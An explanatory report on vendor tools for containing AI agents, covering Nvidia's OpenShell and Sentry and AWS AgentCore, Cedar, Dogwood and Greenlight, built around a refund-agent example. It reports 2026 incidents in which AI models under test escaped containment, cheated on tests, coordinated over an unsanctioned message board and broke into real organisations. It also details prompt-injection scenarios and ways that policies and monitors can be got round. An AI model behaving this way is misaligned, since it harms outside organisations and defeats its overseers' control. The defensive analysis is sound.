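# Compute and hardware vendors as providers of AI agent safety infrastructure

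## Agent safety infrastructure and the companies that sell it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, files, code and networks. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent may send emails, edit files, run programs or move money. Agent safety infrastructure consists of tools outside the model that contain agents, enforce rules on them, and log or stop what they do. These tools come from specialist security firms, the laboratories that develop the models, and compute vendors, which sell chips, servers or cloud capacity for running AI. *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the chip maker Nvidia released a free, open-source agent safety platform in September 2026. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google also offer their own controls.

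Developers also put safeguards into the model itself, chiefly by training it to refuse harmful requests and keep to its task. This training changes what a model is likely to attempt, but not which networks, passwords and tools it can reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three safety-trained Claude models that were taking hacking tests set in fictional companies. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and each model got into a real organisation's systems. Claude Opus 4.7 noted in its written reasoning that the target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The third, an unreleased research model, stopped once it concluded that the target had no connection to the exercise, but it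 had already broken in. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions about the models from three uncontrolled cases. Still, safety training did not prevent any of the three intrusions, whereas closing the connection probably would have.

### Five functions around a refund agent

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, and then either issues a refund through the payment system or passes the case to an employee.

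All of this runs on inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. At each step, the model receives its instructions, the customer's message and a record of the earlier steps, and produces the next action. Suppose the instructions and message total 2,000 tokens (the fragments of text by which providers usually bill), each step adds 500 more, and the case takes eight steps. The model processes 2,000 tokens on the first call, 5,500 on the eighth, and 30,000 across all eight. A chatbot answering the same message once would process 2,000. Providers often charge less for the repeated text, but an agent still uses far more compute per customer than a chatbot does.

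Containment means running the agent in an isolated environment, or sandbox, that limits the files, programs and networks it can reach. The shop's sandbox might permit connections only to the order database, the payment system and the model. If a message tricks the agent into trying to send the customer list to an outside address, the sandbox blocks the connection. Passwords should also be kept out of the agent's reach. In guidance for outside testers, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends keeping the keys that give access to the model outside the sandbox. The shop can similarly keep its payment credentials in a separate program that attaches them only to requests that have passed a check.

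That check is policy enforcement, which compares each action an agent attempts with written rules and allows or blocks it. The refund agent can't move money directly, so it submits a request with an order number, an amount and a destination. The enforcement program confirms that the order belongs to this customer, that the amount does not exceed the price paid, and that the money is going back to the original card. A person must review any refund above $100. The same request gets the same answer every time, which makes the rules easy to audit, but they catch only what somebody thought to write down, so forty false claims of $90 each would pass.

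A guardrail is a filter or classifier, often itself an AI model, that inspects a model's inputs or outputs. The shop needs one because a customer's message can contain instructions aimed at the agent, phrased in more ways than any list of rules could cover. The guardrail estimates how likely a message is to be an attack, so it misses some attacks and flags some honest messages. If it misses 2% of 1,000 fraudulent messages, 20 reach the agent. If each yields at most one refund, the $100 rule limits the loss from unsupervised refunds to $2,000, even if the agent grants all 20. A false-alarm rate of 1% on 50,000 honest messages would delay 500 customers with genuine complaints. The shop can make the guardrail stricter, but this causes more delays and takes more staff time.

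Logging and shutdown come last. The log records each model call, request and decision. A monitor checks it for patterns that no single action reveals, such as forty $90 refunds going to accounts that all opened on the same day. A person or an automated system must then be able to end the run and withdraw the agent's access. Anthropic built a version of this for its own tests in August 2026. Its classifier blocks a suspected escape attempt before it executes, ends the task and alerts a human.

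An agent that gained control of the machine it runs on could edit the logs kept there or switch off the monitor. Out-of-band enforcement avoids this by placing the monitoring and blocking on a system that neither the agent nor its host machine can alter. One candidate for this system is a data processing unit (DPU), a separate processor that handles a server's network, storage and security traffic. This gives hardware makers something to offer that software-only companies lack.

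### Who sells the tools, and what pays for them

Chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel earn their money from processors and the systems built around them. They can afford to give safety software away if it helps sell hardware. Wheatley writes that few companies have more invested in the success of AI agents than Nvidia.

Cloud providers, the largest of which are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, rent out computing capacity and charge by use. They can also charge for guardrails and log storage on the same bill.

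AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to their models by the token or by subscription. Coding agents are among the first AI products that companies will pay meaningful sums for, which Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, attributes to their ability to work unsupervised. Labs therefore have a strong financial interest in customers being willing to let agents work without supervision.

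Independent security companies sell protection itself, usually by subscription, priced by the number of users or devices or the volume of data. CrowdStrike, which OpenAI hired to check its account of the summer's events, is one example. These companies may have more to protect as inference grows, but they do not sell the inference.

These groups overlap. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and develops the Gemini models, and Microsoft sells cloud capacity and security software. For any product, it helps to ask which of the company's revenues would fall if the product worked badly and which would fall if it worked well.

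### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Five days later OpenAI (2026) identified the intruders as two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with their refusals turned down and without the classifiers it applies to its products. The models had left the test environment to look for the test's answers.

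In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said that the agents had internet access from 8 July and compromised Hugging Face on 11–13 July. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, and OpenAI found no effect on its customer data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). The research organisations METR and Redwood Research independently examined the agents' behaviour. Summarising their findings, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

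OpenAI's chronology suggests that monitoring depends on how people respond to alerts as well as on the quality of the detectors. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents in an earlier run of the same kind of test. Responders traced the activity to the test and let it continue after on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, a day before the agents reached the internet, and noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the July breach, but OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

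Other labs searched their own records. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, went through 141,006 test runs, and on 30 July disclosed the three incidents described above, the earliest from April. They involved six runs and three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. On 9 September it added a fourth case that its first search had missed, and according to Infosecurity Magazine, a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more. Meta confirmed an incident of its own on 6 August. On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google said that no damage resulted and that it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, that is, as a failure of the model to follow human intentions (Xinhua, 2026, *Google's Gemini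 hacks 3 real companies in security test*).

Many of the breaches at four AI labs in one summer came from a single failure. Irregular, a company that tests models on the labs' behalf, had run the evaluations behind the Meta and Google cases, Anthropic's first three, and a further set at OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular had confirmed these breaches were all part of the same issue, and argued that a misconfigured test environment is more a problem of supplier management than of model capability. That seems right for the Irregular cases, but it does not fit the Hugging Face breach, in which the models got past a barrier that OpenAI had built to contain them.

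On 28 July, staff at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving their research systems. Of 122 runs of a single hacking challenge, 10 had included unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, with 19 such actions in total. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 was among the models involved, noted that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. When network access is left open on purpose, restraining an agent depends on rules about permitted targets and on live monitoring.

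In September, OpenAI confirmed what it called the "wiki incident", in which its agents had written to outside websites, but only after Reuters had broken the story (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said standards for sharing such incidents were overdue, in a statement printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI's review covered roughly 50 petabytes of data and that the Hugging Face breach remained the most severe case it had found.

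The largest figure in circulation comes from Mills (2026), who reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of problematic episodes. That total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the episodes had caused no known harm. Labs run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large count.

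Buyers paid attention all the same. By 27 July the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had published its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) for security chiefs who run agents. According to the post-mortem, hundreds of them had reviewed it. The hardware analyst Patrick Moorhead told Osmonbekov that security was becoming more important to companies choosing technology partners. Nvidia said in announcing its own product that recent incidents had "underscored the need" for open tools to control long-running agents, according to ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026). This is good evidence that people are concerned, but rather weak evidence that they are spending money on the problem. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in saying that such tools are needed.

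The July breaches are less clearly relevant to ordinary customers than the headlines suggested. They happened in tests from which the labs had removed their usual safeguards, and both OpenAI and Anthropic maintain that the protections on their released products would have caught or blocked the behaviour. The shop with the refund agent, unlike the labs, is not asking a model to hack anything. One lesson does carry over to the shop, because Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating whatever executes code, granting each program the least access it needs, using credentials that expire quickly, and monitoring the accounts that machines use. Security companies were already selling all of these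 measures before compute vendors took an interest in agents.

Compute vendors have different incentives for doing the same work. The refund agent uses inference whenever it runs, so a restraint that makes the shop confident enough to hand over more cases raises the shop's compute bill. A restraint that cuts runs short, or leads the shop to keep a person on the job, lowers it. When does a seller of compute have reason to supply good restraints on agents?

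## How Nvidia's agent safety platform works

Nvidia released its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. Its software half, OpenShell, runs agents in sandboxes and checks their external connections. The other half, Sentry, watches the same agents from a separate processor, Nvidia's BlueField-4 DPU. On the OpenShell product page, Nvidia describes the combination as an "open reference system design", a published plan that customers and server makers can build from.

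In its launch post, Nvidia (2026) compares agents with the early web, when a page could infect the computer that displayed it. Browsers then began to isolate each page in its own tab, and Nvidia argues that this kind of protection let online business grow faster. The comparison implies that well-restrained agents will spread faster too.

To see how the platform handles a request, suppose the shop runs its refund agent on the servers in Nvidia's design, and the agent has just read the complaint about the cracked kettle.

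### The request inside OpenShell

Before the agent starts, the shop writes a policy in YAML, a plain text format for settings. The policy lists the folders the agent may use, the addresses it may contact and the programs that may contact them. OpenShell's gateway, which manages all the shop's sandboxes, creates a sandbox and passes the policy to a supervisor. The supervisor launches the agent and enforces the policy. The limits on files and processes stay fixed until the shop destroys the sandbox, but the network rules can change while the agent works.

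The first limits come from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, confines the agent to the listed folders. By default, the agent can write to its working folder and a temporary one, can read but not change the system folders, and cannot open anything else. OpenShell uses another Linux feature, seccomp, to block system calls (requests that programs make to the kernel) that could help an agent escape, such as those for attaching a new file system or reading another program's memory. The agent also runs without administrator rights. All these limits also apply to any program the agent writes or starts.

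According to Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the sandbox by default runs without these file restrictions if the kernel lacks Landlock, as kernels older than Linux 5.13 do, or cannot open one of the listed folders. It records a high-severity warning when this happens. Operators can make the sandbox refuse to start instead, and Nvidia recommends this wherever a gap in file isolation would be unacceptable.

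Next, the agent looks up the order. The sandbox has a private network whose only exit is OpenShell's proxy, a program that relays traffic. The proxy checks the destination, the port (the numbered channel on the receiving machine) and the program that opened the connection, and refuses the connection if no entry in the policy matches. It also takes a cryptographic fingerprint of each program at first use, so it can refuse connections from an altered program that the agent later swaps in under the same name.

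To make these decisions, OpenShell contains a copy of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source rule engine. *Sandbox Architecture*, a design document from OpenShell's code repository, says that OPA evaluates every outbound connection. Its rules are in a language named Rego. A simplified rule for the order database would read:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.host == "orders.shop.example"
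    input.port == 443
    input.program == "/usr/bin/python3"
}
```

The first line refuses every connection by default. The block then allows any connection that meets all three conditions, and another block would add another exception. A Rego rule describes an acceptable connection and OPA checks whether a given one fits, so the order of the rules does not matter. In OpenShell, the YAML file lists the permitted addresses and programs, and the Rego rules test each connection against that list, so most users need to write only YAML.

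The proxy can also inspect individual requests within a permitted connection. Each web request has a method, such as GET for reading or POST for submitting, and a path that identifies its target, so the shop could let the agent read orders but not change them. Nvidia's tutorial, *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy*, first shows the proxy blocking a request by default, then adds a read-only rule of this kind. OpenShell offers similar rules for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Because most web traffic is encrypted, the proxy decrypts it using a certificate created for that sandbox, inspects it, then re-encrypts it and sends it on.

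These finer rules are easy to get wrong. If the shop lists an address without naming the type of traffic, the proxy checks only the destination, port and program, and relays whatever the agent sends. Even with inspection switched on, the proxy defaults to "audit" mode, in which it logs forbidden requests but still forwards them. Nvidia recommends starting in audit mode, because untested rules can break an agent's work, and switching to blocking once the logs look right.

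The agent now asks the payment system for a refund. An OpenShell rule can permit POST requests to the refunds path, but for ordinary web interfaces the rules cover only the method and path, and the refund amount is usually in the body of the request. The shop therefore still needs its own program to check the refund's details. OpenShell can make sure that the agent cannot bypass that program.

The agent holds a placeholder instead of the real payment password. The supervisor substitutes the real password only after the connection and the use of that password have both passed their checks. If a fraudulent message persuaded the agent to reveal all the information it had, the fraudster would get the placeholder instead of the password.

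Calls to the AI model work in much the same way. The agent sends its prompt to an internal address, inference.local, where a router intercepts it. Nvidia's *Which sandbox runtime handles model authentication at the gateway* (2026) explains that the router strips out any credentials the agent supplied and inserts the real key. The router can also choose the model. Nvidia's March post introducing OpenShell described keeping sensitive material with an open model on the user's machine and sending requests to outside models, such as Claude or GPT, only when the policy allows. The shop could use this to keep customers' addresses in-house. This protection fails if someone also adds the model provider's address to the ordinary network rules, because an agent with a stolen key could then bypass the router.

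Agents sometimes need access that nobody anticipated. If the refund agent tries to open the courier's website to look for a damage report, the proxy blocks it and sends the request to a human operator. If the operator approves, the address stays open for as long as the sandbox exists. The agent can also propose changes to its own policy. To help people judge these proposals, OpenShell's policy prover uses formal logic to check whether a policy stays within limits set by the organisation. It either proves that no permission exceeds those limits or identifies an action that would. This is useful when rules interact in ways that are hard to follow by eye. The proof covers only what the agent is permitted to do, so it doesn't show that the agent will use its access to refunds honestly.

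The supervisor's location matters because an agent that controlled the supervisor could lift its own restrictions. The May 2026 version of Nvidia's *How OpenShell Works* described the supervisor as running inside every sandbox. In an October post, Nvidia (2026) says it runs "completely separate to the sandbox". Nvidia may have moved it between May and October, since the company's overview of version 0.1 mentions "new isolation primitives".

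The supervisor is separate from the sandbox but runs on the same machine. In the October design, OpenShell and the agent both run on Nvidia's Vera processors. An ordinary software container shares its server's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let an agent escape the sandbox and take control of everything else on the server, including the supervisor. OpenShell can instead use small virtual machines, each with its own kernel, which makes escape harder. On clusters run with Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, OpenShell can also ensure that an agent that escapes has no administrator rights on the server. That option is off by default, and Nvidia has not verified that it works with the company's own software for sharing graphics processors (GPUs).

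### The check on a separate processor

Nvidia designed Sentry in case an agent takes over its server. According to Nvidia's post on Sentry (2026), BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the model, with agents running on the Vera processor on one side and the model running on the other.

This is a strong position because an agent cannot decide anything without its model. If Sentry blocks the refund agent's fifth model call, the agent cannot choose its next step. However, a script the agent had already started would keep running and could send data out without the model. Sentry therefore also has to control access to tools and data, which Nvidia says it does.

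The refund agent's next prompt reaches BlueField-4 after OpenShell's router adds the key. There it passes through DOCA Tower, a gateway that inspects traffic in both directions. DOCA is Nvidia's software toolkit for BlueField, and Tower builds on Envoy, an open-source proxy. According to Nvidia, Tower decrypts the traffic and checks it against OPA rules, the same kind OpenShell uses. Even someone with full control of the server can't reach Tower's copy of the rules.

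Traffic alone does not reveal which program produced it. DOCA Argus identifies the program by reading the server's memory from BlueField-4, so the server needs no monitoring program. Sentry combines the traffic and memory data. It can accept a request only if it comes from a container whose fingerprint matches the one the shop approved, whose running programs are unaltered, and whose components are on an approved list. If the refund agent downloaded a hacking tool and used it to contact the payment system, Tower might detect nothing unusual in the request even though Argus found an unfamiliar program in memory.

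Sentry also uses AI models to classify what agents send and receive, like the guardrail in the shop example. The models can check a message before it goes through, which delays it, or check a copy while the original goes ahead. With a copy, a harmful request may arrive before the check finishes. Nvidia intends these models to detect when an agent drifts from its task, which rules about addresses and methods cannot do.

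When Sentry finds a violation, it can quarantine the agent, which Nvidia says takes milliseconds. That speed would matter most where people are slow to act on an alert, as they were at OpenAI in June. But if quarantine is automatic, a false alarm would interrupt a legitimate refund, possibly after the payment but before the shop's records were updated.

BlueField-4 also records events separately from the server's logs. Investigators can confirm where these records came from and detect later changes to them.

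None of this helps much when a harmful action looks exactly like a permitted one. An agent that issues a $90 refund for a kettle that was never broken uses the right program, address and password. Soon after OpenShell's launch, the security company Trend Micro praised its isolation but pointed out that it did not inspect what agents told one another through MCP, so it could not stop one compromised agent from misleading the rest. Nvidia has since added rules for MCP traffic, and Sentry's classifiers may catch some bad messages. But a rule that allows or blocks a tool cannot be used to check whether the information passing through that tool is true.

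### What needs Nvidia hardware

Wheatley described the September platform as free and open-source. That description fits OpenShell, which Nvidia publishes under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may use, change and sell it. It fits Sentry less well. Nvidia calls Sentry a "security software framework", and the word "open" in the platform's name seems to refer to the overall design.

OpenShell also runs on several companies' chips. The May 2026 version of Nvidia's *Support Matrix* listed Linux on x86-64 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make, and on 64-bit Arm processors. It also listed Macs with Apple chips, on which the kernel limits apply inside a Linux virtual machine. It did not list an Nvidia chip as a requirement.

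| Layer | Open source? | Runs on other makers' hardware? | Needs Nvidia silicon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and system-call limits (Landlock, seccomp) | Yes, part of Linux | Yes: Intel, AMD and Arm | No |
| OpenShell's gateway, supervisor and network proxy | Yes, Apache 2.0 | Yes: Intel, AMD and Arm | No |
| OpenShell's credential handling and model router | Yes, Apache 2.0 | Yes, with local or outside models | No |
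| OpenShell's policy prover | Yes, Apache 2.0 | Yes | No |
| DOCA Tower (traffic inspection) | Builds on open-source Envoy, but not announced as open source itself | No | Yes, BlueField-4 |
| DOCA Argus within Sentry (memory reading) | Not announced as open source | No | Yes, BlueField-4 |
| Sentry's quarantine and protected records | Not announced as open source | No | Yes, BlueField-4 |

A company with AMD servers can use the sandbox, the network rules and the hidden passwords for free. Sentry, the part that keeps working after an agent has taken over the server, requires Nvidia's BlueField-4 chip. Nvidia builds that chip into every compute and storage system in its current Vera Rubin range, so buyers of those systems already have the hardware for Sentry.

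On 21 October, Nvidia extended the plan into the OpenShell Reference Architecture, in which Vera Rubin systems run the models, Vera processors run the agents and OpenShell, and BlueField-4 runs Sentry. *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the architecture also extends to smaller machines such as the DGX Spark, a desktop computer. Nvidia recommends an all-Nvidia system for the architecture, but OpenShell itself does not require one.

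### From chatbot filters to named adopters

Nvidia's earlier safety tool, NeMo Guardrails, came out in April 2023, when most companies were building chatbots. Developers used this open-source toolkit to check what users typed and what the model replied, and to keep conversations on permitted topics. The toolkit was part of the application it protected. By March 2026 Nvidia was arguing that this was not enough for agents that run for hours, hold passwords and can write their own tools. In its post introducing OpenShell, Nvidia called guardrails inside the process they are guarding "the critical failure mode".

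The same post argued that existing tools could offer only two of safety, capability and autonomy. An agent that has to ask permission for everything is safe but needs constant attention, while one with full access and no supervision is left to enforce its own limits. OpenShell was meant to provide all three by placing the limits in the agent's environment.

Nvidia launched OpenShell together with NemoClaw, a package built around OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works continuously for its user. A single command installs OpenClaw inside OpenShell with Nvidia's Nemotron models. By default, NemoClaw blocks unlisted network addresses and asks the user whether to allow them. NemoClaw has been in early preview since 16 March, and Nvidia's release notes have reached version 0.0.135, so it is changing quickly and is probably not yet ready for businesses to rely on.

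Parts of Sentry also predate the summer's incidents. On 31 May Nvidia announced Argus and other DOCA security tools for a BlueField-4 storage system, presenting them as a way to control agents. The September launch, which referred to agents breaking out of test environments, combined existing hardware tools with OpenShell under a new name.

Nvidia has since listed many more partners, but their involvement varies. The October architecture covers Linux and Kubernetes products from Canonical, SUSE and Red Hat, and can run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Red Hat also contributes code to OpenShell. Channel Post MEA's *Red Hat and NVIDIA Support a New Class of Autonomous Agents* reported that joint work to integrate OpenShell with Red Hat's AI platform was "underway", which is a commitment to build the integration but isn't evidence that customers are using it.

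Windows support is at a similar stage. The May support matrix listed Windows as experimental and only through WSL 2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows. The October announcement added a second route, Microsoft Execution Containers. Landlock and seccomp exist only in Linux, so a native Windows version would need Microsoft's containers to replace them. The announcement shows that Microsoft and Nvidia have a way to do this, but not that companies already rely on it.

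Nvidia says companies can run agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others on OpenShell. This does not necessarily mean those developers are cooperating closely with Nvidia, because Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run inside OpenShell without modification. The labs would be making a larger commitment if they used OpenShell to contain their own experiments. Nvidia says it is working with model builders on using OpenShell for advanced model research.

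Nvidia made its clearest statement about adoption on 1 December, when it named ten American organisations that had adopted OpenShell: CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM, Nous Research, Palantir, Perplexity, Rockwell Automation, ServiceNow and Skild AI. They range from a consultancy to a robotics company, so interest extends beyond security firms. The release's summary does not specify whether "adopted" means a trial, a service that customers depend on, or something in between. Several of the ten sell their own software and may offer OpenShell to customers without running many agents in it themselves. OpenShell is less than nine months old, and there is still little public evidence of production use.

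### Speed figures and missing tests

Nvidia has given more figures for speed. Gibson's report includes Nvidia's statements that Vera processors deliver twice the performance of x86 processors and that Sentry lets a server run up to 20% more agents, presumably by moving security work off the main processor. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils security tech for Vera Bluefield-4 STX* reported Nvidia's claims that the BlueField-4 storage system detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than comparable tools and enforces rules at up to 800 gigabits per second. The December release added a figure of up to 20 times for running safety models on another Nvidia chip. Nvidia does not appear to have published tests to support any of these figures, and those given as "up to" are best cases.

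CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips and has Nvidia as a shareholder, found that sandboxes started more than three times as fast on Vera as on a leading x86 processor, and that agents completed their cycles of work 1.8 times as fast. A single rack supported more than 11,000 agent environments at once. These figures appear in a summary that Nvidia's AI model wrote for the October post. The summary doesn't name the x86 processor or the tasks, so an outsider could not repeat the test. The figures are still more informative than the other claims because someone other than Nvidia did the measuring.

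They also concern the speed of Nvidia's processors, but buyers of safety tools need to know how accurate the tools are. There appears to be no public independent test of how many escapes Sentry catches or how many agents it stops by mistake.

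## How the cloud providers' agent controls work

A shop that rents its computing can get agent controls as services from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google. All three can place checks between an agent and its tools. AWS can compare the amount of a refund with a written limit, while Microsoft and Google concentrate on which agent is calling, which system it is calling and whether the text looks dangerous.

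### The refund agent on Amazon's cloud

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for renting AI models, and AgentCore is a set of services for running agents. Customers can use the AgentCore services together or separately, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*.

The refund agent starts in AgentCore Runtime. By default each session gets a microVM, a small virtual machine with hardware-enforced isolation, so an agent handling one customer's complaint cannot read the memory of an agent handling another's. Runtime also offers ordinary rented servers, where a session can last 14 days and several agents can share a machine. Sharing suits agents that work on the same files, but it isolates them less. Session isolation doesn't limit which outside addresses an agent can contact, so the shop has to restrict those in its network settings.

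The agent then fetches the complaint about the cracked kettle and looks up the order. It reaches the tools for both jobs through AgentCore Gateway, which relays requests from agents to tools, models and other agents. AgentCore Identity obtains the key or temporary access token that each outside system requires, so the shop doesn't have to write passwords into the agent's code.

Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's set of filters for harmful or sensitive text, can inspect traffic at the same point. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes checks on the input and output of each gateway call. If the complaint contains a hidden instruction to refund a different card, the guardrail can block it before the agent reads it. Guardrails also works with models that AWS doesn't host. A developer can use AWS's ApplyGuardrail interface to check text going to or from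 an OpenAI or Gemini model.

Next, the agent asks for the refund. AgentCore Policy, which AWS released for general use in March 2026, compares the request with the shop's rules before the gateway passes it on. The rules are in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for deciding who may do what. This rule permits refunds of up to $100:

```
permit (
    principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
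    action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
)
when {
    principal.hasTag("username") &&
    principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
    context.input.amount_cents <= 10000
};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway. The last condition reads the amount from the request. The amount is in whole cents because Cedar's ordinary comparison operators work on whole numbers. OpenShell's web rules, by contrast, cover only a request's method and path.

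Policy blocks anything that no rule permits, so a request for $100.01 fails. But one matching permit is enough to allow a request. If a colleague later writes a broader permit for the same tool, a $400 refund will pass even though the first rule is still in place. A "forbid" rule overrides every permit, so it is the safer way to set an absolute ceiling.

Small errors in these rules can change what they allow. The refund example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but its rule tests for amounts below 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. AWS also offers to turn plain-language instructions into Cedar (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). This helps people who can't write Cedar, but somebody still has to read the resulting rules closely enough to catch such errors.

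The shop's tool design also limits what the rules can control. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AWS uses the gateway's list of tools to generate the list of things a rule can mention. If the refund tool accepts only an order number and works out the amount later, no Cedar rule can limit the amount.

All this applies only to requests that go through the gateway, so the shop still needs the network restrictions and the hidden credentials.

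### Rules based on earlier actions

An ordinary Cedar rule applies to one request at a time, so it cannot check whether a manager approved a refund ten minutes ago or how much the agent has already paid out. AWS now has a second open-source language, Dogwood, for rules that depend on earlier actions. Every valid Cedar rule is also valid in Dogwood, so customers can keep their existing rules.

AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example rule that permits a sale of shares only if somebody approved the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. The shop could write an equivalent rule for refunds above $100, requiring the order number and amount to match. Dogwood can also count earlier actions or add up their values over a period of up to 24 hours, according to AWS's August documentation.

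This doesn't stop the forty false claims of $90 if the shop opens a new session for each customer, because Dogwood's history covers a single session and every count starts again from zero. If a whole day's cases ran in one session, a rule could limit the day's total, which would include the $3,600 in false claims but also any honest refunds. AWS also requires the caller to supply the session's identifier. If the agent's own code chooses it, an attacker who controls the agent can start a new session whenever a limit approaches, so a program outside the agent should choose it.

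Agents can also make several requests at once. Suppose a rule caps completed refunds at $100 per session and the agent requests two $60 refunds at the same time. Neither has finished when Policy checks the other, so both pass and the shop pays $120. InfoQ (2026) compared this to a familiar problem in distributed computing, where a rule that works when events happen in sequence fails when they overlap. A rule that counts requests instead of completed refunds should catch the second refund. AWS advises customers to wait for one action to finish before starting another that depends on it.

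Dogwood's history rules also require the gateway and all its tools to be in the same AWS account and region. This may be a problem for large companies, many of which deliberately spread their systems over several accounts. If a request passes through third-party software, the company must write code to carry AWS's identifying token through it.

Cedar is simple enough for software to prove general facts about a set of rules, for example that no request above $100 can ever pass. AWS also gave up this advantage in Dogwood. InfoQ reported that Cedar's tools can't analyze a set of rules containing history conditions, which is why AWS built a separate language.

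### Greenlight and AWS re:Invent

On 1 December 2026, at its re:Invent conference, AWS introduced Greenlight, a service that may fill this gap. Greenlight, now in preview, checks rules with automated reasoning, the kind of formal logic that OpenShell's policy prover uses. In *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, Wheatley (2026) described the problem AWS wants to solve, which is that agents spend much of their time waiting because companies make a person review each important decision.

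A language model first drafts rules from material the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Greenlight then looks for conflicting rules and for routes to resources the agent should not reach. Before accepting a change, the customer can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that approved rules go either to AgentCore Gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from AWS. Developers can also use Greenlight in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

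The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), noted that AgentCore Policy already enforced rules outside the agent. Dickson saw Greenlight's advance as checking the rules before they reach the agent. Greenlight works through the possible orders of tool calls, including cases where a rule depends on earlier events. It looks for permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous together, such as permission to read the customer list and permission to send email. If Greenlight does this reliably, it restores much of the analysis that Dogwood lost.

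A proof holds only if its assumptions do, and Dickson praised AWS for documenting them. The analysis assumes that tools accurately report what they did, so the proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover other spellings. Greenlight's access check covers the runtime and gateway that the customer names, but does not establish that the agent cannot reach a different gateway. The analysis also returns no answer to some questions.

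Greenlight is still in preview and has no track record in everyday use yet. Delta Air Lines plans to use it to check that agents follow the airline's policies, and LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company, wants to use it to check its agents against thousands of lenders' rules.

AWS announced other controls at the same conference. Faisal (2026) reported in *AWS re:Invent* that Bedrock would get spending limits, which could stop an agent caught in a loop from running up a large bill. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) also lists Nitro Sandboxes alongside the company's new chips. Nitro is AWS's own server hardware, which does much the same job as a DPU. The name suggests that the sandboxes rely on this hardware for containment, but the brief does not explain how they work.

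### Where Microsoft and Google put the same check

Microsoft's controls start with Entra, the identity directory many companies already use to decide which employees can sign in to which systems. Entra Agent ID adds agents to the directory, each with its own identity and a human sponsor. When the refund agent needs the payment system, it requests an access token from Entra, which can deny the request if the agent lacks permission or its recent activity looks risky. At this stage Entra can check which agent is making the request and which system it needs, but not the size of the refund.

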